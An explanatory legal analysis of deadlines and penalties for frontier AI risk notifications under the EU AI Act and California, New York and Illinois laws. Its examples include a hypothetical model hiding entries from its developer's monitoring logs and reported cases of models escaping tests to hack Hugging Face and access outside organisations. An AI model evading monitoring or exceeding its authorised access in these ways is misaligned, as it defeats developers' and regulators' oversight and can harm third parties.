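# Penalties and enforcement for late or missing frontier AI risk notifications

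## The deadlines and the path from a missed one to a penalty

Frontier AI risk notifications are documents that developers of the most capable AI models must by law send to a public authority by a deadline. Some report that a model has crossed a threshold of computing power above which the law presumes it could cause large-scale harm. Others report that something has gone wrong, such as a model deceiving the company that built it, and others are routine risk summaries due every few months.

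The European Union and three US states, California, New York and Illinois, have passed laws that require notification of frontier AI risks. All four set financial penalties for failing to notify, with maximums ranging from $1 million per violation in California to 3 percent of turnover in the EU. California's legislature wrote in its act that the government needs prompt notice of new risks so that it can monitor, assess and respond to them. A notice that arrives after the danger has passed is of little use for this, so the deadline matters nearly as much as the notice.

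### Who must notify, and whom

Under the EU AI Act, only providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk have a duty to notify. A provider is a company or other body, based anywhere, that develops a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks) and places it on the EU market. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* estimates that training on that scale costs tens of millions of euros. A provider can argue in its notice that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides. The Commission's AI Office supervises these models.

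The EU duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not issue fines until 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act*, a note from a society of technology lawyers.

California was the first state to act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", defined as those who have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. That threshold is ten times the EU's. A large frontier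 developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer in California must report critical safety incidents, which roughly means catastrophic harm, deaths or injuries from a stolen or uncontrolled model, or a model dangerously deceiving its own developer. But the act's penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a company below the revenue line must report an incident but faces no penalty under the act if it doesn't.

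New York and Illinois copied California's definitions almost word for word, as the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* show. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The RAISE Act and Illinois's act, which began as Senate Bill 315, both take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois delays some duties until 2028, including yearly outside audits, but not incident reporting.

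The three states differ in who receives the reports. In California, the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) reviews them, but only the Attorney General can sue over them. New York sends reports to a new office inside its Department of Financial Services (DFS), and that office must consider passing them on to the Attorney General. Illinois has developers report incidents to its emergency management agency and, at the same time, to the Attorney General, who can sue.

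### The deadlines

The entries below are based on the European Commission's *Article 52* and *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), AGORA's copy of SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) and *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*.

| Law | What the developer must send | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice that a model meets, or will meet, the compute threshold | European Commission | Without delay, and within two weeks at most |
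| EU AI Act | Report of a serious incident | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Without undue delay |
| EU Code of Practice | First report of a serious incident | Same | 2 days: serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure<br>5 days: serious cybersecurity breach<br>10 days: a death<br>15 days: serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights duties |
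| EU Code of Practice | Follow-up reports | Same | At least every four weeks until the provider resolves the incident; final report within 60 days after that |
| California | Report of a critical safety incident | Cal OES | 15 days |
| California | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use (large developers) | Cal OES | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets in writing |
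| New York | Report of a critical safety incident | DFS office | 72 hours |
| New York | Summary of internal-use risk (large developers) | DFS office | Every three months, or on another schedule that the office accepts |
| New York | Disclosure statement on ownership and contacts (large developers) | DFS office | Before operating a frontier model in the state; renewal every two years or on a material change |
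| Illinois | Report of a critical safety incident | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | 72 hours |
| Illinois | Summary of internal-use risk (large developers) | Emergency management agency | Every three months, or on another schedule that the agency accepts |
| Illinois | Disclosure statement on ownership and contacts (large developers) | Emergency management agency | Before operating a frontier model in the state; renewal every year or on a material change |
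| All three states | Warning of an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours |

The deadlines run from different events. The EU's two weeks begin when the model meets the threshold or the provider knows that it will. The Code's day counts begin when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement in an incident, and California's 15 days begin when the incident is discovered. The 72 hours in New York and Illinois begin once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. In New York, a formal determination also starts the 72 hours.

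The EU's two-week deadline for notification can pass before the model is fully trained. Providers reserve computing power in advance, so they can know long before training ends that the total will exceed 10^25 operations. On this reading, a provider that decides on 1 June to start a run of 3 × 10^25 operations, due to finish in September, would have to notify by 15 June. The Act mostly does not apply to research and development before a model reaches the market, but the European Commission lists the duty to notify among the exceptions.

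The day limits for reporting serious incidents have less legal force because they come from the Code of Practice, which providers may sign to show that they comply with the Act. For providers that show compliance another way, the only time limit is the Act's requirement to report "without undue delay". A signatory that reports a death on day 12 has missed a deadline, whereas for a provider outside the Code, someone would first have to argue that the delay was "undue". Even signatories have some leeway, because the Code's limits apply "save in exceptional circumstances".

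The schedule for California's three-month summaries is even looser. A large developer can switch to any other reasonable schedule by telling Cal OES in writing, so it can move its own deadline and is unlikely to miss it. In New York, the office must agree to the change.

### Five steps from a missed deadline to a penalty

A missed deadline can lead to a penalty only if all five conditions are met. For example, a hypothetical company, Tarn, uses its newest model for its own engineering work in California. On 1 March, an engineer notices that the model has been hiding entries from the logs Tarn uses to monitor it. Fifteen days later, on 16 March, Cal OES has received no report. Tarn sends one on 20 May.

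1. The duty applied. If the model's training, with all the fine-tuning added in, came to 9 × 10^25 operations, Tarn is not a frontier developer and owed no report. If the training passed 10^26 but Tarn took in only $400 million last year, it did owe a report, but the act provides no penalty.
2. The deadline passed. Tarn maintains that the engineer saw what looked like a software fault, and that the company discovered an incident only on 10 May, when its investigation ended. If a court accepts this, the report of 20 May came on day ten and was on time. The same argument would be harder to make in New York or Illinois, where facts that support a reasonable belief are enough to start the clock.
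3. The authority learned of it. Suppose that Tarn had sent nothing in May either. The model did its work inside the company and nobody outside was hurt. What Cal OES sees from Tarn is then exactly what it sees from a developer that has had no incident at all.
4. The authority could prove it. A former employee tells the Attorney General that people at Tarn knew in March. The messages from that month, however, speak of a "logging bug", and the engineer remembers the dates differently. The Attorney General has good reason for suspicion and no document that fixes the day of discovery.
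5. The authority chose to act. This time the messages are clear. But the incident caused no harm, Tarn did report in the end, and the Attorney General's lawyers have larger cases waiting. Since nobody else can sue for the penalty, a decision to leave the matter alone is final in practice.

Most public argument about these laws concerns the penalty cap, the most that a law allows for one violation. The cap matters only after all five steps. When a developer decides whether to report, it faces something closer to the expected penalty, which is the detection probability multiplied by the likely penalty. The detection probability is the chance that the authority both learns of the missed deadline and can prove it. If an authority learns of half of all missed deadlines and can prove half of those, the detection probability is one in four. An authority that often declines to act lowers the likely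 penalty, because every case it drops counts as a penalty of zero.

### Late, missing, incomplete and false notices

None of the three states has a separate penalty for reporting an incident late. They penalize a large developer that "fails to report" an incident "as required", in the wording that the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) shares with California's act. The time limit is part of what the law requires, so a report on day 16 in California should fall under the clause. The laws set no daily amount. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, and a court would have to decide how much worse a two-month delay is than a two-day one.

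A notice is missing if the developer had a duty to send one and never did. The same clauses cover it. A developer that realises in April that it should have reported in March can file late, which gives the authority the first evidence of the breach, or stay silent and hope the authority doesn't find out. Unless the authority treats late filers more leniently or has another way to find those that never file, the more honest company is easier to punish. Staying silent is less useful with the EU's threshold notice, because the Commission can still bring the model under the systemic-risk rules by designating it once it learns of the model.

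An incomplete notice arrives on time but lacks something the law requires. Short deadlines make gaps likely, since a company rarely understands an incident within 72 hours, and all three states let developers file an amended report when they learn more. The Code of Practice goes further by not requiring some items, such as a root cause analysis, in the first report. A signatory that lacks some information must say so in the report, so a declared gap is not a fault under the Code. Illinois's act sets a stricter minimum, requiring the developer to give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and a short description. California's act lists similar contents, but as features of the reporting mechanism that Cal OES must build, which leaves slightly more room to argue that an incomplete report still counts as a report.

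A notice can be complete and on time but still misleading. California's act forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, unless they made the statements in good faith and the statements were reasonable under the circumstances. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) contains the same ban and exception, as does Illinois's law. The ban may not cover a developer that lied only about when it discovered an incident, because it is unclear whether a false date counts as a statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk.

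A developer that reports late may not need to lie to conceal that it missed the deadline. The three states require an incident report to give the date of the incident, but not the date when the developer discovered it or first had reason to believe it had occurred. The Code of Practice likewise calls for the dates when the incident began and ended, but not the date when the provider became aware of its model's part in it. Tarn's report of 20 May could truthfully give 1 March as the date of the incident. Cal OES would see the 80-day gap, but could not tell from the report whether Tarn had taken a long time to notice the incident or had noticed it earlier and delayed reporting it.

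## The European Union: fines of up to 3 percent of turnover

Of the four laws, only the EU's sets a penalty cap that grows with the size of the company. The AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's *Article 101* reproduces the current text of this clause, including the amendments of July 2026. The cap is EUR 15 million for any provider with a turnover below EUR 500 million. For a start-up with EUR 20 million in annual sales, that is three-quarters of a year's turnover.

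For the largest developers, the cap is billions of dollars. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported revenue of about $403 billion for 2025, so 3 percent is about $12.1 billion. Meta reported about $201 billion, which gives a cap of about $6 billion. Press reports put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at about $13 billion, for a cap of about $390 million. The Alphabet figure assumes that the Commission would count the whole group's turnover, as it does in competition cases, although Article 101 mentions only the provider's. The "preceding" financial year is presumably the one before the Commission's decision. If so, a fast-growing company could face a much higher cap by then than when it missed the deadline.

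### What the Commission must find

A missed deadline alone does not justify a fine. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and that it did at least one of four things:

- infringed a relevant provision of the AI Act
- failed to comply with a request for documents or information, or supplied information that was incorrect, incomplete or misleading
- failed to comply with a measure that the Commission requested
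- failed to give the Commission access to a model for evaluation

Late and missing notices fall under the first ground. The other grounds cover a provider's conduct once the Commission starts asking questions, and they carry the same cap. A provider that gives a false answer about when it learned of an incident therefore gives the Commission another ground for a fine, and the false answer may be easier to prove than the original delay.

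Negligence is probably not hard to prove when a provider fails to notify the Commission of a training run. A company that spends tens of millions of euros on a run should know roughly how much computing power it will use, and should have someone in charge of telling the Commission. The negligence requirement matters more for incident reports, because a provider may not realize for weeks that its model contributed to harm.

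Article 101 does not set fixed fines for particular infringements. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and the fine must be proportionate, "effective" and "dissuasive". Of these factors, only duration directly distinguishes a two-day delay from a two-month one, and the clause does not specify how much each extra day should add to the fine. The Commission must also take into account any commitments the provider has made, including those in the Code of Practice.

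Before it can impose a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. The provider gets at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes, and the Commission may ignore anything that arrives later. The provider can see the documents behind the findings, but only its outside lawyers and experts get the unredacted file. If fined, the provider can challenge the decision before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

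### From a missed two-week notice to a fine

The hypothetical company Tarn also sells its models in the EU. On 1 June 2027 it books enough computing time for a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations, three times the EU threshold. Training starts on 15 June and takes 90 days. Tarn notifies the Commission on 1 September.

The notice was due in mid-June, because Tarn knew on 1 June that the model would pass the threshold. The exact date depends on the implementing regulation, which starts AI Act time limits on the working day after the event. A provider that learns on a Friday that its model will pass the threshold starts counting on Monday. Two weeks is only the outer limit, so in principle the Commission could object to a notice sent on day 13 by a provider that had everything ready on day one.

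The Commission treats a digital document as received on the day it sends an acknowledgement, and as not received if the file is unusable or it cannot verify the electronic signature. These rules are mainly for evaluations and fine proceedings, and may not cover threshold notices. If they do, a provider that files in the last hour of the last day would be on time only if the Commission sent an acknowledgement that same day.

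To prove the infringement, the Commission first has to show that the duty applied, which should be fairly easy. The Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for these models lists computing resources and energy use among what providers must document and hand over on request. The Commission can also check the compute figure with a common rule of thumb, which estimates six operations per parameter (a number that the model learns in training) per token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 300 billion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, would have used about 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (1.7 × 10^13), or 3 × 10^25 operations.

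The Commission would need cluster bookings, budgets or internal plans to establish when Tarn knew its model would meet the threshold, because the compute total does not show this. But the two weeks also start when the model meets the threshold, whatever the provider expected. If Tarn's training ran at a steady pace, it passed 10^25 operations after a third of the run, on about 15 July, so the notice was due by about 29 July at the latest. Even if Tarn persuades the Commission that its June plans were for a much smaller model, its notice was nearly five weeks late.

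Tarn could also argue that its model was never dangerous enough to count as a systemic-risk model. This would not excuse its failure to notify, since a provider is supposed to make that argument in the notice. According to the Commission's guidelines FAQ, if the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties for such models stop applying only when the provider is told. If the Commission rejects it, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. A provider that does not notify because it believes its model is exempt may therefore find later that it has also skipped the risk assessments and other work the Act requires.

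The Commission would probably judge the seriousness of the delay by what it lost in the meantime. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives signatories four weeks after notifying the Commission to confirm a Safety and Security Framework, the document that describes how a company will manage its models' risks. The four weeks run from the actual notice, so a late notice delays the framework too. If Tarn has signed, it has until the end of September to confirm its framework, instead of mid-July. The framework must also be confirmed at least two weeks before the model's release, which is the only limit on how far a late notice can push it back.

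If Tarn had never sent the notice, it could be exposed to a fine for much longer. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, but for continuing conduct the five years begin only when the conduct stops. A failure to notify arguably continues until the provider notifies. On that reading, the five years begin when Tarn files its late notice, so a provider that never files can't wait for the limit to expire. Any request for information, request for model access, invitation to a formal dialogue or opening of proceedings restarts the five years, up to a total of ten. Time spent before the Court doesn't count.

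### From a late incident report to a fine

The Commission's case is harder to make if the late document is a serious incident report, because Article 55 of the Act requires only a report "without undue delay". The two-day and five-day limits are in the Code of Practice, although *The EU's general purpose AI code of practice key takeaways*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, wrongly attributes them to the Act.

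The first ground for a fine is an infringement of the Act, and the Code is not part of the Act. Suppose Tarn has signed the Code, learns that its model contributed to a death, and reports this 40 days later. It has missed the Code's ten-day limit by a month, but to fine Tarn, the Commission still has to find that 40 days was an "undue" delay under Article 55.

It would have a decent argument, because the companies and experts who worked on the Code settled on ten days for a death, Tarn accepted that limit, and the first report can leave out what Tarn doesn't yet know. Tarn could reply that the circumstances were exceptional, which the Code allows for. It could also cite the Code's own caution, in which Samwald and colleagues wrote that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, and argue that missing a deadline should not by itself prove a breach of the Act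 either.

A provider outside the Code has more freedom over when to report, since it never agreed to the ten-day deadline. But in its *General FAQ* on the Code, the European Commission tells such providers to explain how their own measures comply with the Act, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code's. A provider that has told the Commission it reports deaths within 30 days will struggle to explain why it took 40, and one that never set a limit would have to explain why.

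Article 55 requires providers to track and document serious incidents as well as report them, which could help the Commission. A company with no record of when it learned of an incident has an obvious defence against a charge of late reporting, but the missing record may itself infringe the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a summary by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, signatories have also promised to monitor media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and other outsiders clear ways to report incidents. A signatory that missed a widely reported death linked to its model would therefore struggle to argue that the mistake was innocent.

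### What signing the Code changes

Signing the Code of Practice does not affect the two-week threshold notice required by Article 52, because the Code covers only the duties in Articles 53 and 55. It does apply to incident reports, and its fixed deadlines make a late report easier to identify.

In return, signatories get a more favourable position with the regulator, though no immunity. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the Act, the Code gives no presumption of conformity, the legal assumption that anyone who follows an approved standard has complied. The AI Office may still consider a provider's adherence when monitoring compliance and count it in the provider's favour when setting a fine. Providers outside the Code may face more requests for information and model access, because the AI Office knows less about how they work.

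It is unclear how much the Commission would reduce a signatory's fine for a late incident report. It must take the signatory's commitments under the Code into account, but the signatory would have broken one of them by reporting late. A signatory that followed the rest of the Code and reported a few days late might deserve more credit than one that signed but never built a reporting process.

In the first year, until 2 August 2026, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet carried out all their commitments as acting in good faith. Samwald and colleagues left room to exempt small and medium-sized companies from some reporting commitments, but an exemption would not remove their duties under the Act. They also wrote that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This may reassure a provider's lawyers, but it doesn't mean that the Commission will overlook a late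 report.

### The tools short of a fine

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical compliance dialogues, meetings in which Commission staff question a provider about its safety work, as a "first tool of choice". The Commission reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough. Most of the relevant providers have signed the Code, so a late notice will often come from a company that the AI Office already talks to regularly.

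If talks with the provider fail, the Commission can request documents and information under Article 91 without first opening proceedings. This is the most useful power for a missed deadline, because the evidence is usually a date in the provider's own files.

Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model. Under the implementing regulation, it can demand access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, at any level available to the provider's own employees. The Commission can also make the provider turn off any logging that would show what the evaluators did, and it can appoint outside experts after checking their ties to the provider over at least the previous 12 months. An evaluation could show that a model has dangerous abilities or that its provider understated its size, but it is unlikely to show which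 day someone noticed an incident.

Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. In urgent cases, the Commission can also order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. These measures require only initial evidence of an infringement (a prima facie finding) and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. A late notification would rarely qualify on its own, but it might if the model is still causing harm.

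The Commission can designate a model that its provider never notified, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. It does not have to prove intent or negligence to do so. After designating the model, the Commission can still punish the provider under Article 101 for failing to notify.

The AI Act appears to give the Commission no power to impose periodic penalty payments, which build up for each day that a company fails to comply. The Commission has this power under the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, two EU laws for large online platforms and other digital companies. Those payments can reach 5 percent of a company's average daily turnover for each day, or about $1.8 million a day on OpenAI's reported 2025 revenue. Article 101 of the AI Act mentions a "periodic penalty payment" when it explains how to set the amount,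 and the implementing regulation repeats the phrase in its rules on limitation periods. But both texts describe the Commission's power as covering only fines, and a court is unlikely to infer a daily penalty from a passing reference.

The rules are weak against late notices because no penalty accumulates automatically after a provider misses the deadline. The Commission can only treat a longer delay as a reason for a larger eventual fine, or send a formal request and penalise the provider for not answering it.

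### The record since August 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reports that the implementing regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, eight days after the fining power. The Commission has therefore had a full procedure for almost as long as it has had the power to fine. It has also said that the AI Office has built the "structures and competencies" for enforcement, but it gave no staff numbers.

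The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, noted that providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their Article 55 duties. He also reported that the AI Office had appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

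On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies worldwide, as The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported. It didn't name them. A spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright. Ten days later he said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases", according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

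Regnier was answering questions about incidents at two American developers. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic had said that its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. By 9 October the Commission had asked both companies for information about the attacks, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The AI Office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relayed this from Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

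When the Commission followed up in November, it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The first question suggests that the Commission did not believe it had a complete count four months after the companies' first disclosures.

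According to the Chinese business reporter 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped lead its work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post. If he was right, the EU had received no incident report before OpenAI disclosed the breach. But as a member of Parliament, he may not have known what the AI Office had received in confidence.

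Uuk's newsletter describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, if needed, market removal and fines. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to check providers' declarations on matters such as compute use. Such checks would help most with threshold notices, where the Commission depends on a provider's own figures for a model it may not have heard of.

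As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had announced no fine under Article 101. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against the two companies, which could open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

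If these proceedings open, they may not test the reporting deadlines, because the people who spoke to Bloomberg described a possible failure of risk assessment during internal research. A case about poor risk assessment would have a stronger legal basis than one about a late report from a test. The Act exempts research, so lawyers doubt that it covers models that escape from a test. However, the Commission's list of duties that apply even during development, which was not exhaustive, included assessing systemic risks but not reporting incidents.

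OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the incidents in July, when their duties applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines. The limitation rules do not exclude conduct from before 2 August, when the power to fine took effect, but a provider could object that the Commission should not use that power retroactively. The objection would be strongest for a report that arrived late but before 2 August. If a provider still owed a report after that date, the Commission could fine it for the delay from 2 August on.

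## California: up to $1 million per violation

No California authority can fine a developer under SB 53. The state has to sue for the money, and only the Attorney General can bring the suit. The penalty clause is two sentences long. As Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* reproduces it, a large frontier developer is liable for a civil penalty if it does any of four things:

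- fails to publish or transmit a "compliant document" that the act requires
- makes a false or misleading statement that the act forbids
- fails to report an incident "as required" by the act's reporting section
- fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework, the document in which it publicly describes how it manages catastrophic risk

The amount depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. There is no minimum.

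A developer's framework can add deadlines to those in the act. The framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for legislators shortly before the bill became law. Suppose a hypothetical company, Tarn, promises in its framework to tell the state about any incident within three days, then reports one on day ten. Tarn has met the act's 15-day deadline but broken its own framework. The maximum penalty is the same as for missing the act's deadline, so a cautious lawyer would advise Tarn to leave the promise out.

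### A lawsuit instead of a fine

California's Attorney General has to go to court to seek a penalty, and the state collects nothing until a judge agrees or the developer settles. In the EU, the Commission can impose a fine itself, and a provider that disagrees has to challenge it in court.

Tarn's report of 20 May was 65 days late if the company discovered the incident on 1 March. The Attorney General can subpoena documents and witnesses before suing, under a general power that California gives the heads of state departments. If Tarn refuses to comply, the Attorney General has to ask a judge to enforce the subpoena. Once the Attorney General files suit, each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath. At trial, the state has to show that Tarn more likely than not discovered the incident by early March. If it does, the court sets the penalty, and Tarn can appeal.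 Like most civil cases, this one would probably end in a settlement, which would leave the clause's ambiguities unresolved.

The Attorney General has less to prove here than the Commission, which must show that a provider acted intentionally or negligently. California's clause has no such condition for a missed report. If Tarn's report sat in the wrong inbox for two months, Tarn still failed to send it on time, although a court would presumably treat an honest mistake as less severe.

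The Attorney General may have much less time to act than the Commission, which has five years. The clause sets no time limit for suing, and California generally gives the state one year to sue over a statutory penalty. If that limit applies and runs from the missed deadline, a developer that keeps an incident secret for a little over a year could escape the penalty. To seek a penalty after that, the Attorney General would have to argue that the violation continues for as long as the report is missing.

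### What the text settles

The act sets no penalty for a developer with revenue below $500 million that misses a deadline. The Attorney General might sue such a company under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation for business practices that break other laws. The company would argue that the legislature chose to leave smaller developers out of SB 53's penalty clause, and that the state should not get around that choice.

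Neither a district attorney nor a company harmed by an unreported incident can sue for the penalty. The private lawsuit the act does allow is for employees whose employer retaliates against them for speaking up, according to *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe.

### What a court would have to decide

If a report arrives 200 days late, the maximum penalty is $1 million if the whole delay is one violation, or $200 million if each day is a separate violation. One violation is the far more natural reading, because the clause penalizes a failure to report "an incident", and there was only one incident. California also sets daily penalties explicitly in other laws. A hospital that fails to report an adverse event, such as surgery on the wrong patient, can owe up to $100 for each day of delay, and SB 53 has no similar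 provision. The length of the delay would then matter only in judging the violation's severity, so a developer that already expected to pay the full $1 million would face no further penalty under the clause for waiting longer.

Five unreported incidents should count as five violations, with a combined cap of $5 million. But the act doesn't define where one incident ends and the next begins. If Tarn's model hides log entries on five days in March, Tarn can point to the act's definition, which describes a model that "uses deceptive techniques". The plural suggests that a run of similar deceptions by one model is a single incident. The argument would be weaker if five different models had hidden entries in five different systems.

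The Attorney General would sometimes be the one arguing that several events were a single incident. Under the act, property damage is catastrophic only if more than $1 billion of it arises "from a single incident". Suppose a Tarn model, acting without human oversight, carries out five cyberattacks that each cause $250 million in damage and hurt nobody. Tarn would owe a report only if the attacks counted as one incident, with $1.25 billion in total damage, so the state could establish at most one violation.

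It is less clear whether the penalty covers late summaries of internal-use risk. The words "as required" clearly bring in the 15-day limit for incidents, but for documents the clause covers only a failure to transmit a "compliant" one. If a summary was due on 31 March and Tarn sent it in June, Tarn could argue that "compliant" describes what a document contains, and that it did transmit a compliant one. The Attorney General would answer that on 1 April Tarn had failed to transmit a document it owed, and that sending it later did not undo this. The Attorney General has the better argument, since on Tarn's reading a developer could ignore the three-month schedule and send several years' summaries at once.

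It may still be hard to show that a summary is missing. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the web page that leads to the state's reporting portal, repeats the duty to send a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. A developer that made no assessment in a quarter could say that it had nothing to summarise. The act requires a developer's framework to cover internal-use risk, so the Attorney General might do better to accuse the developer of breaking its framework. The duty also has no start date, so a court might have to work out when the first three months ended.

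The 24-hour warning rule requires a developer to "disclose" the incident to an appropriate authority, but the penalty clause covers a failure to "report". A court would probably treat the two words as equivalent, because the warning is part of the same reporting section. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection assumed that a developer that has alerted the police must still report to Cal OES within 15 days. On that view, a developer that tells nobody has missed two deadlines over one incident, and the Attorney General could ask for up to $2 million.

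A fast-growing company might also dispute whether it was a large developer at the time. Suppose Tarn took in $400 million in 2025 and $600 million in 2026, and never reports an incident it discovers on 20 December 2026. Its revenue for the previous calendar year is below the $500 million threshold on the day of discovery, but above it by 4 January 2027, when the report is due. The penalty probably applies, because the failure to report occurs when the deadline passes.

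### Cal OES receives the reports, the Attorney General sues

Cal OES must review every incident report from developers and may review those from the public. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the act's reporting section, Cal OES may pass incident reports to the legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". It must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The Attorney General's office is presumably an appropriate agency, but Cal OES has no duty to send it a late report or tell it that a report was late.

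The permission to share does not cover the summaries of internal-use risk. Cal OES must limit access to these to "personnel with a specific need to know", and it is unclear whether the Attorney General's lawyers could qualify. Cal OES could probably tell the lawyers that a summary had not arrived, since this reveals nothing about its contents. The lawyers could then subpoena the summary from the developer.

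The reporting section gives Cal OES no power to order a developer to file a report, demand its logs or inspect its offices. When Tarn's report arrives on 20 May with an incident date of 1 March, Cal OES can ask about the delay, but Tarn doesn't have to answer. To get a binding demand, Cal OES has to persuade the Attorney General to take up the case.

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (ARI, 2025), a paper from an advocacy group, argues that the act provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the act more favourably, as one that trusts companies to manage their risks while empowering government bodies to check their claims. But it also says California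 still has to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. On missed deadlines, ARI's description is closer to the text of the act.

Cal OES might eventually receive fewer reports. It can designate a federal reporting rule as a substitute for California's if the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter. Developers could then declare that they will follow the federal rule, which might not require them to report anything to California. Breaking the federal rule would still violate SB 53, but the Attorney General would have to prove that a developer had missed a federal deadline, probably with evidence held by a federal agency.

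From 2027, Cal OES must also send the legislature and the Governor a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. The act doesn't require Cal OES to count late incident reports, though it may do so. The public has no other way to find out how many were late, because the incident reports are exempt from California's public records law.

### From a share of training costs to a fixed cap

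California's legislature had earlier passed a bill with much larger penalties, SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener wrote in 2024. It would have capped penalties at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for repeat offences. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the lowest cap for a first offence was about $10 million, ten times SB 53's. For a model that cost $1 billion, the caps would have been $100 million and $300 million.

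According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, however, those penalties depended on a model causing death, injury, property damage or theft, or posing an imminent risk to public safety. A developer that was two months late in reporting a harmless incident would probably have escaped them. SB 53's penalty is far smaller but applies to a missed deadline even if the model caused no harm. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for monetary penalties, whereas SB 1047 would also have let the Attorney General seek an injunction, a court order that could have made a developer file a missing report.

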